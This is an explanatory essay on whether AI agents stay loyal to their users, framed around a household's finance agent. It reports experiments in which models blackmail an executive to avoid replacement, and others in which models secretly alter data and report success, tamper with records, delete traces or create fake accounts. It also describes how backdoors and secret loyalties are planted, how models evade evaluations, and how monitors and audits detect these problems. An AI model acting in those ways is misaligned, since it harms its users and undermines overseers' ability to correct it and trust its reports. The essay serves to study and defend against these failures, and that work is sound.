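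Even the provider may not know that its agent gives bad advice. Companies usually compare two versions of a message by counting how many customers buy. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that this test can't distinguish a message that helps the traveller find a better trip from one that promotes a worse trip with a higher commission, because both produce a booking. A company that keeps whichever version sells more could therefore end up with a disloyal agent without anyone deciding to cheat customers.

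### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known experiments on unintended disloyalty are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each of 16 models played an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions also gave it the goal of serving American interests.

The model could learn from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the model to threaten anyone. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often it tried to blackmail Kyle. They then removed the model's assigned goal and stated that the new system had the same goals as the old one, so that the only remaining motive was to avoid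 being replaced.

| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a planned replacement | Blackmail with a planned replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it had no conflicting goal and did not face replacement. In a related test, every model leaked secret blueprints to a competitor at least some of the time when the competitor shared the model's assigned goal. Direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high for an agent with access to a family's mailbox.

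The researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave and closed off the decent alternatives, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent will blackmail its user. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. Anthropic acknowledged all this and said it knew of no such case in real use.

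Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the models recognised a test and played along, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour.

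Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the blackmail arose because Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of a model using tools. On their account, the model was in the unfamiliar role of an email agent, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. Kyle would have received the same email whatever the cause, but if they are right, the blackmail was an accident of training and not evidence that the model had a settled wish to survive.

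The researchers then looked for training that would prevent this. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

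Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on scenarios like the test. A low score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence of loyalty if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios.

Newer models have failed in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each of twelve models in charge of a simulated research project that included an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. The only other model to act covertly was Kimi K2.6, in one run. Here too, the researchers had searched for scenarios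 that produced failures, so the counts can't be used to rank the models.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case of attempted coercion. An agent running on OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library maintained by volunteers. When one of the volunteers rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent targeted a stranger and did not use its own user's secrets, but the case makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail tests as pure fiction. An ordinary household is much more likely to lose money to a biased recommendation than to be threatened by its agent. However, a threat could do more damage, so the household has some reason to keep its most embarrassing emails out of the agent's reach.

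### Loyalties that someone planted

Someone may also make a model disloyal on purpose. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. This actor, whom they call the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive at the AI developer. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

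Secret loyalties differ in how broadly they activate and how freely the model acts on them. If the principal were the owner of the costlier fund, the possibilities might look like this:

| | The model takes a fixed action | The model chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **A narrow trigger activates the loyalty** | It recommends the fund whenever a user mentions a retirement account | When a user mentions a retirement account, it does whatever will help the owner most |
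| **The model looks for opportunities everywhere** | It works a recommendation of the fund into any conversation where it would fit | It may also tone down a complaint about the owner or overlook an email with a competitor's offer |

The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor that benefits someone. A model in the bottom right corner is more like a corrupt adviser who uses judgement, and no list of forbidden phrases or actions would describe its behaviour.

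Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) treats a secret loyalty as a measurable change in probability. In simplified form:

Δ = P(favours the principal | trigger) − P(favours the principal | no trigger)

If a model recommends the more expensive fund to 10% of savers normally and to 60% when the trigger is present, Δ is 0.5. Each recommendation may be defensible by itself, since some advisers would make it honestly. The bias shows up only across many conversations, so a household that sees only its own is unlikely to notice it.

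Kwon and colleagues argue that the threat deserves attention because secret influence over AI models is becoming more valuable as the models are used on classified military networks, in national laboratories and to develop their own successors. They also argue that the main ingredients already exist. Researchers have shown separately that attackers can cheaply plant text in training data, that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and that a model can pick up traits from data that looks harmless. Lamerton and Roger have trained narrow loyalties into small open-weight models, and auditors who could only converse with the models failed to find the loyalties.

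The paper's example from a released product is weaker. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, Musk's company, said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its maker. If so, the behavior doesn't meet the paper's definition, which requires intent, but it does show that a widely used model can defer to one person without disclosing this to users.

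The authors think the threat can be addressed mainly because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. This gives investigators something specific to look for, which they may not have when a model has gone wrong in a more general way. They can list the people and organisations most likely to have planted a loyalty, give the model the same task with only the names changed, and see whether one of them gets better treatment. In the household's case, they would swap the two funds' names and leave the fees as they were. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it treats one name as special.

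They also recommend that developers restrict who, even among their own executives, can change the training process, and that governments buy models from several companies and get their testing tools from someone other than the developer. Monitoring a disloyal model while it runs can limit it to subtle, low-stakes actions.

That last safeguard would help an army or a laboratory substantially, but it wouldn't do much for the household, because steering it to a fund that costs half a percentage point more is a subtle, low-stakes action. Testing whether the model favors a particular beneficiary also has limits. The investigator may leave the real beneficiary off the list, and the model may behave well when it detects a test. Someone with access to the training process could also corrupt the monitor. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor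 in a safety filter.

The broader kinds of secret loyalty are still speculative. A comment on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* stresses the difference between a model that subtly favours someone and one that plans strategically on their behalf. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that existing research has explored only part of the range of possible loyalties, although the author worries most about the broader ones at the edges of that range. A catastrophe such as a secretly controlled army would probably require one of these broader loyalties, but a narrow loyalty with one fixed action would be enough to cost a family $48,000.

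### Training an agent to bargain for its user

The term "AI loyalty" predates today's agents. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) observed that people expect a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser to act in their interest, but that nothing required AI systems to do so. They called a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts its users' interests first.

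Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried to measure and train loyalty in situations where the two sides know different things, as when a tenant's agent bargains with a landlord. Developers usually train models to be helpful and honest, but a helpful, honest answer to the landlord can hurt the tenant. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget and lease constraints during a negotiation.

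They built 10,298 artificial cases from 42 kinds of situation. In 27 of these, such as salary negotiations, insurance claims and visa applications, the agent had to make progress for its user without revealing facts that the other side could exploit. A second model played the other side. It didn't have the user's private record and tried to work out the secrets from the agent's reply. The leakage score was

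L = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the seriousness of secret *i*, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how much of it the other side could recover, from 0 to 1.

The household's secrets in its negotiation with the roofer might be its top price (seriousness 3), its deadline (2) and its lack of another quote (1). If the agent reveals the price (1), hints at the deadline (0.33) and hides the lack of another quote (0), then L = (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 = 0.61.

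The other 15 kinds of situation tested whether outsiders could manipulate the agent. It had to choose among three options, such as three investments, from a mix of sound evidence and planted material like fake reviews, invented experts and false deadlines. The right choice was the one the sound evidence supported.

To train a model, the researchers had it write several replies to the same message. They scored each reply by its progress on the task minus half its leakage score, then adjusted the model's weights to make the higher-scoring replies more likely. In the manipulation cases, a correct choice backed by sound evidence scored highest. Arrows in the table point from the results before training to the results after. The researchers didn't train the first two models.

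| Model | Progress on the user's task | Leakage score | Correct choice despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 19% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% → 60% | 58% → 19% | 54% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% → 63% | 37% → 6% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin-8B | 51% → 62% | 57% → 13% | 52% → 80% |

Training made these small models much more discreet, and they also got more done for their users. Most of the improvement remained when a different model played the other side. Instructing the models to think about loyalty was less reliable. It cut Llama's leakage to 19% but didn't change Marin's. Training in mathematics didn't consistently make the models more loyal, so one can't assume that a more capable model will be more loyal. When the trained models leaked, it was mostly by adding a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

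The results are promising for accidental disloyalty, with some reservations. The researchers generated the training and test cases in the same way and scored one reply at a time, whereas in a real negotiation the other side gets many chances. A real landlord may also have a credit report before the negotiation starts. The trained Llama model still made the wrong choice in more than a quarter of the manipulation cases. The method depends on the good faith of whoever does the training, because a company could use the same kind of scoring to make an agent protect a fund's interests against its customers.

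### What if the user is in the wrong?

In Huang and colleagues' account of loyalty, an agent must put truthfulness, legal duties and other people's safety ahead of its user's wishes, and may keep the user's secrets only where the user has a right to keep them. If one of the adults asked it to leave $6,000 of cash earnings off the tax return, it would have to refuse. It could decline to tell the roofer the family's top price, but it could not invent a competing quote.

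The researchers checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. So the models had not learned to protect secrets by lying. But the researchers had left out cases in which the law requires disclosure, such as listing earlier visa refusals on an immigration form, so their results don't show whether a trained agent would disclose information when legally required to.

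When a user breaks the law, an agent can fail by helping to hide it or by acting against the user without permission. Lynch and colleagues simulated a founder named Marcus who was closing his company and had quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, wrote a reply that hid the payment, and removed it from the accounts. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it helped at first, then found more evidence, passed Marcus's private information to the lawyer, and warned the investors after he had told it to stop.

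In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. Under the published rules for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a model should raise its concerns or refuse to help, but should not try to enforce the law itself.

Refusing would leave Marcus's investors uninformed, but it is still the better default for a household's agent, which sees only part of its user's life. A $6,000 deposit that looks like hidden income may be a loan from a sister. If the agent refuses by mistake, the family can explain or do the work themselves, but they can't take back a report to the tax office.

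A model's loyalty to one person can also harm people who have broken no law. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched files that a user's ex-wife had synced, compiled a dossier for their settlement and then deleted the traces of what it had done. The model served its user well, but the ex-wife had never agreed to let an agent read her files.

It may not be clear who the user is. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight models recommended investments for a fictional company in 5,757 trials. When a model reported to the chief executive, its advice shifted towards the executive's private interests without instruction. An agent that takes most of its orders from one spouse might likewise favour that spouse, although nobody has tested this in a family. If a wife asked the agent to move the couple's $10,000 into an account in her name alone, it should ask for her husband's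 consent first, because the money and the agent belong to both of them.

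## Can anyone check that a model is trustworthy?

Companies and governments test models before release, and good results are useful evidence about ordinary mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about a backdoor, because its trigger may never come up in the tests. If a share *p* of prompts contains the trigger, a tester who sends *n* random prompts misses it every time with probability

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

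Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million. A tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. The tester would need to send about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive it about 100 times a day.

By the same formula, a tester who runs *n* random tests without a fault can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that is three in 10,000. This would reassure a household worried about misread wage forms, but an attacker can choose a trigger much rarer than one in a million. If the trigger is a particular string of ten letters, random testing has almost no chance of finding it, because there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, such strings.

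### Targeted tests

A tester who can guess what the trigger might be needs far fewer prompts. If each prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the trigger, about 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of finding it.

A trigger is harder to guess when it combines several ordinary things. Matsuoka's examples are two or three subjects appearing together, a particular set of tools or permissions, and events spread over a long conversation. With 10,000 possible subjects, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. He also points out that testing a model in a chat window can't certify it inside a different harness. A model that has passed every chat test may still have a backdoor that activates only when the model can use both a mailbox and a bank link, as the household's agent can.

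### Models that suspect a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has reason to doubt this. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model misbehaved only when it did not suspect this, just 4% of the tests would be informative, and testers would need 75 million prompts instead of three million.

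That is a worst case. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, but it does make good results harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in one set of tests because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

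UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

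The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test can easily pass it by behaving well.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Even an expert who examines the model itself may not find a backdoor that testing missed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models, finding a backdoor this way is impossible in practice, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

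In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. Honest training produces a classifier *h*. The dishonest company produces a different classifier, *g*, together with a secret key. With the key, it can change any application *x* very slightly into *x′* so that

g(x′) = −g(x)

where +1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The company could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which last few digits to put in the loan amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

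One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If the last digits of an application are a valid signature of the rest, the check reverses the answer. The bank could test as many applications as it likes and never find one that triggers the reversal. Having the classifier's full code wouldn't help it find one, although it might notice that the code contains a signature check.

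The other constructions are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data, but they cover only simple networks. In one, the network compares an input with many random patterns, takes the cosine of each result, and adds up the cosines using learned weights. The company runs the standard training procedure correctly and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws patterns that look random but share a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Adding the key to an application shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision.

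| Construction | Models covered | What an inspector may examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | The model's answers | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse |
| Tampered random numbers, cosine network | Networks with one hidden layer and random patterns | Answers, weights and training data | Finding short vectors in general lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard |
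| Tampered random numbers, ReLU network | Networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | Answers, weights and training data | Finding a weak hidden pattern in noisy data (sparse PCA) is hard, which follows from the planted clique conjecture |

### Do the assumptions still hold?

In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about hard problems, but none of the results published so far refutes these three assumptions.

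The lattice assumption came closest. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices far faster than earlier methods when the problems are very large. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes encryption more efficient. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that two widely used structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the general ones are "apparently still standing". The cosine backdoor relies on general lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports no better attack on general lattices and says that other findings by Anthropic strengthen the case for relying on them. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) says that no practical attack exists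 even for structured lattices.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October also does not rule out one-way functions. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but still far from efficient, and that it gives nothing new for many other hard problems.

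On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses could make particular signature schemes unsuitable for building a backdoor. They would not rule out the backdoor construction itself, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function, and the two companies say that the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected.

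The planted clique conjecture concerns a random network of *n* points in which someone has hidden a group of points that are all connected to each other. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that, despite decades of effort, nobody knows an efficient way to find the group when it is much smaller than √n. If someone found an efficient method, the ReLU construction would lose its support, but the other two would not.

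### Why a real backdoor may still be detectable

The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, which is different from showing that all of them are. The household's agent runs on a language model with many layers, whose weights training has adjusted over and over. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their strongest result for networks with a single hidden layer and a random first layer that training leaves alone, and they call it a proof of concept. They left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. (They did show that the signature backdoor can.)

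An attacker who can only add text to the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't install a rule for recognising triggers that is too hard for the defender to learn. The attacker has to teach the model the rule through labelled examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model, a defender with the same number of similar examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

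Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both did better with more examples when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret was as hard to recover as a cryptographic key.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. A household whose agent has never misbehaved has none, and an attacker can keep it that way by making the trigger rare enough. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training. A developer, or an intruder with full access to its systems, could do either, so whether a backdoor is detectable depends partly on who planted it.

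### Examining the training data

A developer can search its training data for planted text before the model learns from it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends combining filters for suspicious content with records of where each piece of data came from. This requires access to the data, which most developers keep secret even when they publish the model's weights.

The planted text can be a tiny fraction of the training data, since 250 documents were enough for the simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and its filter catches all 250 but wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000. It will flag about a million clean documents, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. The developer can still discard everything the filter flags, because that removes just 0.1% of its data.

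Harmful documents that filters miss are the greater danger. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, foreign agents break into a developer's systems, work out what its filters let through, and fill public code collections with text that would pass them. They also describe a real case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code collections, and DeepSeek later trained its R1 model on it. Users could then get around the model's safety rules by using that text. The case shows that outsiders can get text into a major model's training data, but it is poor evidence of how well developers detect such text, because Pliny helped to publicise it.

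### Searching the weights for a trigger

Someone who has the weights can search for a trigger systematically. In trigger inversion, software starts with arbitrary text, calculates which changes would push the model most strongly towards unusual behaviour, makes them, and repeats this until it finds text that works like a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes a scanner that takes another approach. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text and then tests those fragments as triggers.

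These methods work best on short, fixed triggers. In Kaneko's experiments, an existing inversion method produced examples good enough to reconstruct moderately complex rules, but more complex rules required more examples.

An auditor who has a clean earlier version of the model can compare the two to narrow the search for hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons (the small units that make up a network) in altered open-weight models with the same neurons in the originals. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer that trains a model to stop using a backdoor should therefore check whether the backdoor is still there.

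False alarms are a serious problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose ten of the 10,000 models on a download site have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It flags about ten models with backdoors and 100 clean ones, so a flagged model has only about a 9% chance of having a backdoor. Scanners can flag clean models because many of them produce strange results on certain inputs, even though nobody planted that behavior. The scanner is still useful, since investigators have to examine about 110 models instead of 10,000.

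### Reading a model's internal activity

When a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain information that may not appear in the reply. In Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a detector, called a probe, on the activations of models with backdoors. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe ranked the one with the trigger as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and other backdoors may not leave such a clear trace. Like the tool-call monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, a probe may flag some legitimate calls.

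*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model is trained to describe a set of activations in words, and another is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must have contained.

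Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. An auditor who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed them. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. However, the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions. A plausible description can therefore be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

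*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand models completely towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team has found it difficult to fully explain how a model works, but has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

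The need for them is growing, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Based on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote in *Loss of Oversight* in May that they expected models to become harder to audit and monitor. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this was happening, in some respects faster than they had anticipated.

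### Recording who changed the model

A developer can also keep a record of every change to a model, so that an investigator doesn't have to rely on the weights alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and strict limits on who may access the systems.

Such a log can use cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes that a program computes from data. The fingerprint of the weights file changes completely if anyone alters even one weight. Each entry records the new fingerprint, the person who made the change, the time, and a fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who rewrites an old entry has to rewrite all the entries after it, and an outsider who holds a copy of the latest entry's fingerprint will notice.

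The fingerprints almost never give a false alarm about whether a file has changed, but they don't show whether the change was harmful. The log also can't expose an authorised employee who trains a backdoor into the model and records the work as routine. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues implies that a dishonest trainer may need to tamper only with the random numbers, so a complete record also has to show where those came from. The researchers suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent parties could generate them together.

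Someone who runs a model at home can compare the fingerprint of the downloaded file with the one the developer published. A match rules out tampering by anyone who redistributed the file. But the fingerprint of a volunteer's compressed version will differ even if the volunteer is honest, because compression changes the weights.

### What published weights leave out

An open-weight model is harder to inspect than open-source software. A programmer can read a program's source code and find the line that sends a file to a stranger. A model's weights are billions of numbers with no such line to find, and a planted behaviour may depend on small changes to many of them.

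The weights also don't include a list of the training documents, and an auditor can't reconstruct one from them, because very different collections of text can produce models that behave almost identically on ordinary prompts. Repeating the training would be a stronger check, but it requires the original data, the exact procedure and about as much computing power as the developer used. Even if the developer was honest, repeating the training usually produces slightly different weights, because large computers don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding differences build up.

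Publishing the weights still helps because it lets many independent people search for triggers, read activations and check fingerprints. It also stops the developer from quietly replacing the version that others have examined.

### Is the host running the model it advertises?

A household may choose a model that auditors have examined thoroughly, but the host may run something else. A host can save money by substituting a smaller model or a heavily compressed copy, and the replies may look much the same.

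A tester who has a trusted copy of the model can detect this statistically. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to the trusted copy, then checks whether the two sets of replies differ more than chance would explain. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

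If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets are as similar as replies from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

The researchers set the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time. With an average of ten replies per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had been faithful, chance would have produced one or two alarms. An alarm doesn't prove fraud, though, because compression, different settings or a software fault can also change the replies.

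A dishonest host can make the substitution much harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in ten, the MMD falls to a tenth of its value under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies. The host could also try to recognise test prompts and answer only those with the real model. For a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against. They can detect that the replies have changed since last month, but the provider may simply have updated the model.

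Passing the test also doesn't show that a model is safe. A host will pass if it faithfully runs a model that already has a backdoor. It will also pass if it has added a backdoor with a one-in-a-million trigger, because the replies to ordinary prompts stay the same. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, could give more direct evidence of what the host runs.

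### What the user, an auditor and the developer can each learn

| Question | User of an app | Outside auditor with the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model do ordinary tasks well? | Yes, from experience | Yes, from large tests | Yes, from tests and records of use |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | Only if it fires and the user notices | Sometimes, by searching weights and activations | Sometimes, with the added help of training data and earlier versions |
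| What did it learn from? | Only what the developer publishes | Fragments the model has memorised | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Who changed it? | No | Can find differences between versions, but not who made them | Yes, if the logs are complete and honest |
| Is the host running it? | Rarely | Often, by statistical tests | Yes, on its own machines |

The developer can learn the most about a model, but the user may not trust the developer. An outside auditor is more independent, but needs the developer's permission to see the training data and logs, and the weights too if the model is closed. In experiments, auditors have also failed to find behaviour that researchers had planted. An auditor's certificate is therefore more useful if it states what the auditor could examine and how often the same methods find known backdoors.

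Developers could directly measure how many backdoors auditors miss. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing AI companies' defences by having US intelligence teams attack their security and private security firms try to poison frontier models. If such a firm secretly planted 20 different backdoors and the auditors found 12, the public could estimate that the auditors miss about 40% of them. That estimate would apply only to backdoors like those 20, and a patient attacker would try to build a different kind.

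## Can private data be kept from the company that runs the model?

The surest way to keep private data from the company that runs a model is to run the model oneself. This works today, but models that fit on a home computer are weaker than the best remote ones. A user who needs a stronger model can choose a host that offers confidential computing, which is meant to keep even the host from reading the data. Apple and Meta use it in consumer products, but since 2025 researchers have found several ways to defeat it. Other methods remove identifying details, hide who is asking, or compute on data that stays encrypted.

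### Running a model at home

A computer can run an open-weight model at a useful speed if its fast memory can hold the weights. At 16 bits each, 35 billion weights take up 70 gigabytes (GB), too much for most laptops. A version compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up 17.5 GB but loses some accuracy.

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin measured how fast, in tokens per second, three machines ran two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5. A token is about three-quarters of an English word.

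| Machine | Memory | Tokens per second, 35 billion weights | Tokens per second, 122 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip | 24 GB | 90 | Cannot run it |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro chip | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens a second too slow to be worth using, which rules out the larger model on all three machines. The household might be more patient. If its tax return takes 60 calls and the model writes 500 tokens each time, that makes 30,000 tokens. Writing them takes less than six minutes at 90 tokens a second and nearly half an hour at 18, plus the time to read the papers.

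Limited ability is a bigger problem for local models than speed. Buterin thinks laptop models already handle transcription, summaries, translation and spelling well, even on weaker machines than his. The smaller Qwen model wrote a working game of Snake on the first attempt. It repeatedly failed at a harder cryptographic coding task, which he eventually sent to Claude, which got it right the first time. The local model also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when it is 2,768 km. He still considers local models far from sufficient for much of his programming and other intellectual work.

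Newer models of the same size are probably better, but the household should expect more mistakes from a local model than from the best remote one. Copying figures from a wage form is easy, but working out which childcare costs qualify for a credit is harder, and a mistake there could cost the family money even if a remote provider would never have leaked their data.

A household that runs the model on its own computer depends mainly on whoever trained or compressed the weights, and on how well it can secure the computer itself. A large company might do that better. For people who can't afford a powerful laptop, Buterin suggests that a group of friends buy one machine and connect to it remotely. The others then have to trust whoever looks after the machine, as they would a company hosting the model.

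### Cutting the connection

Without a network connection, even a backdoored model can't send data out. The household could download its emails and this year's tax rules, disconnect the computer, and let the agent prepare the return. The harness and every tool have to be offline too, because an agent that can still reach the mailbox could email the data to someone else.

The computer also has to stay offline after the job is done. A backdoored agent could leave a program or a copy of the wage statement on the disk, and the data could leak once the family reconnects. The household would be safer running the model in a sealed-off environment that never gets a connection and taking out only the finished return. The model could hide a few digits in the return, but the return goes to the tax office, which already has the family's Social Security numbers.

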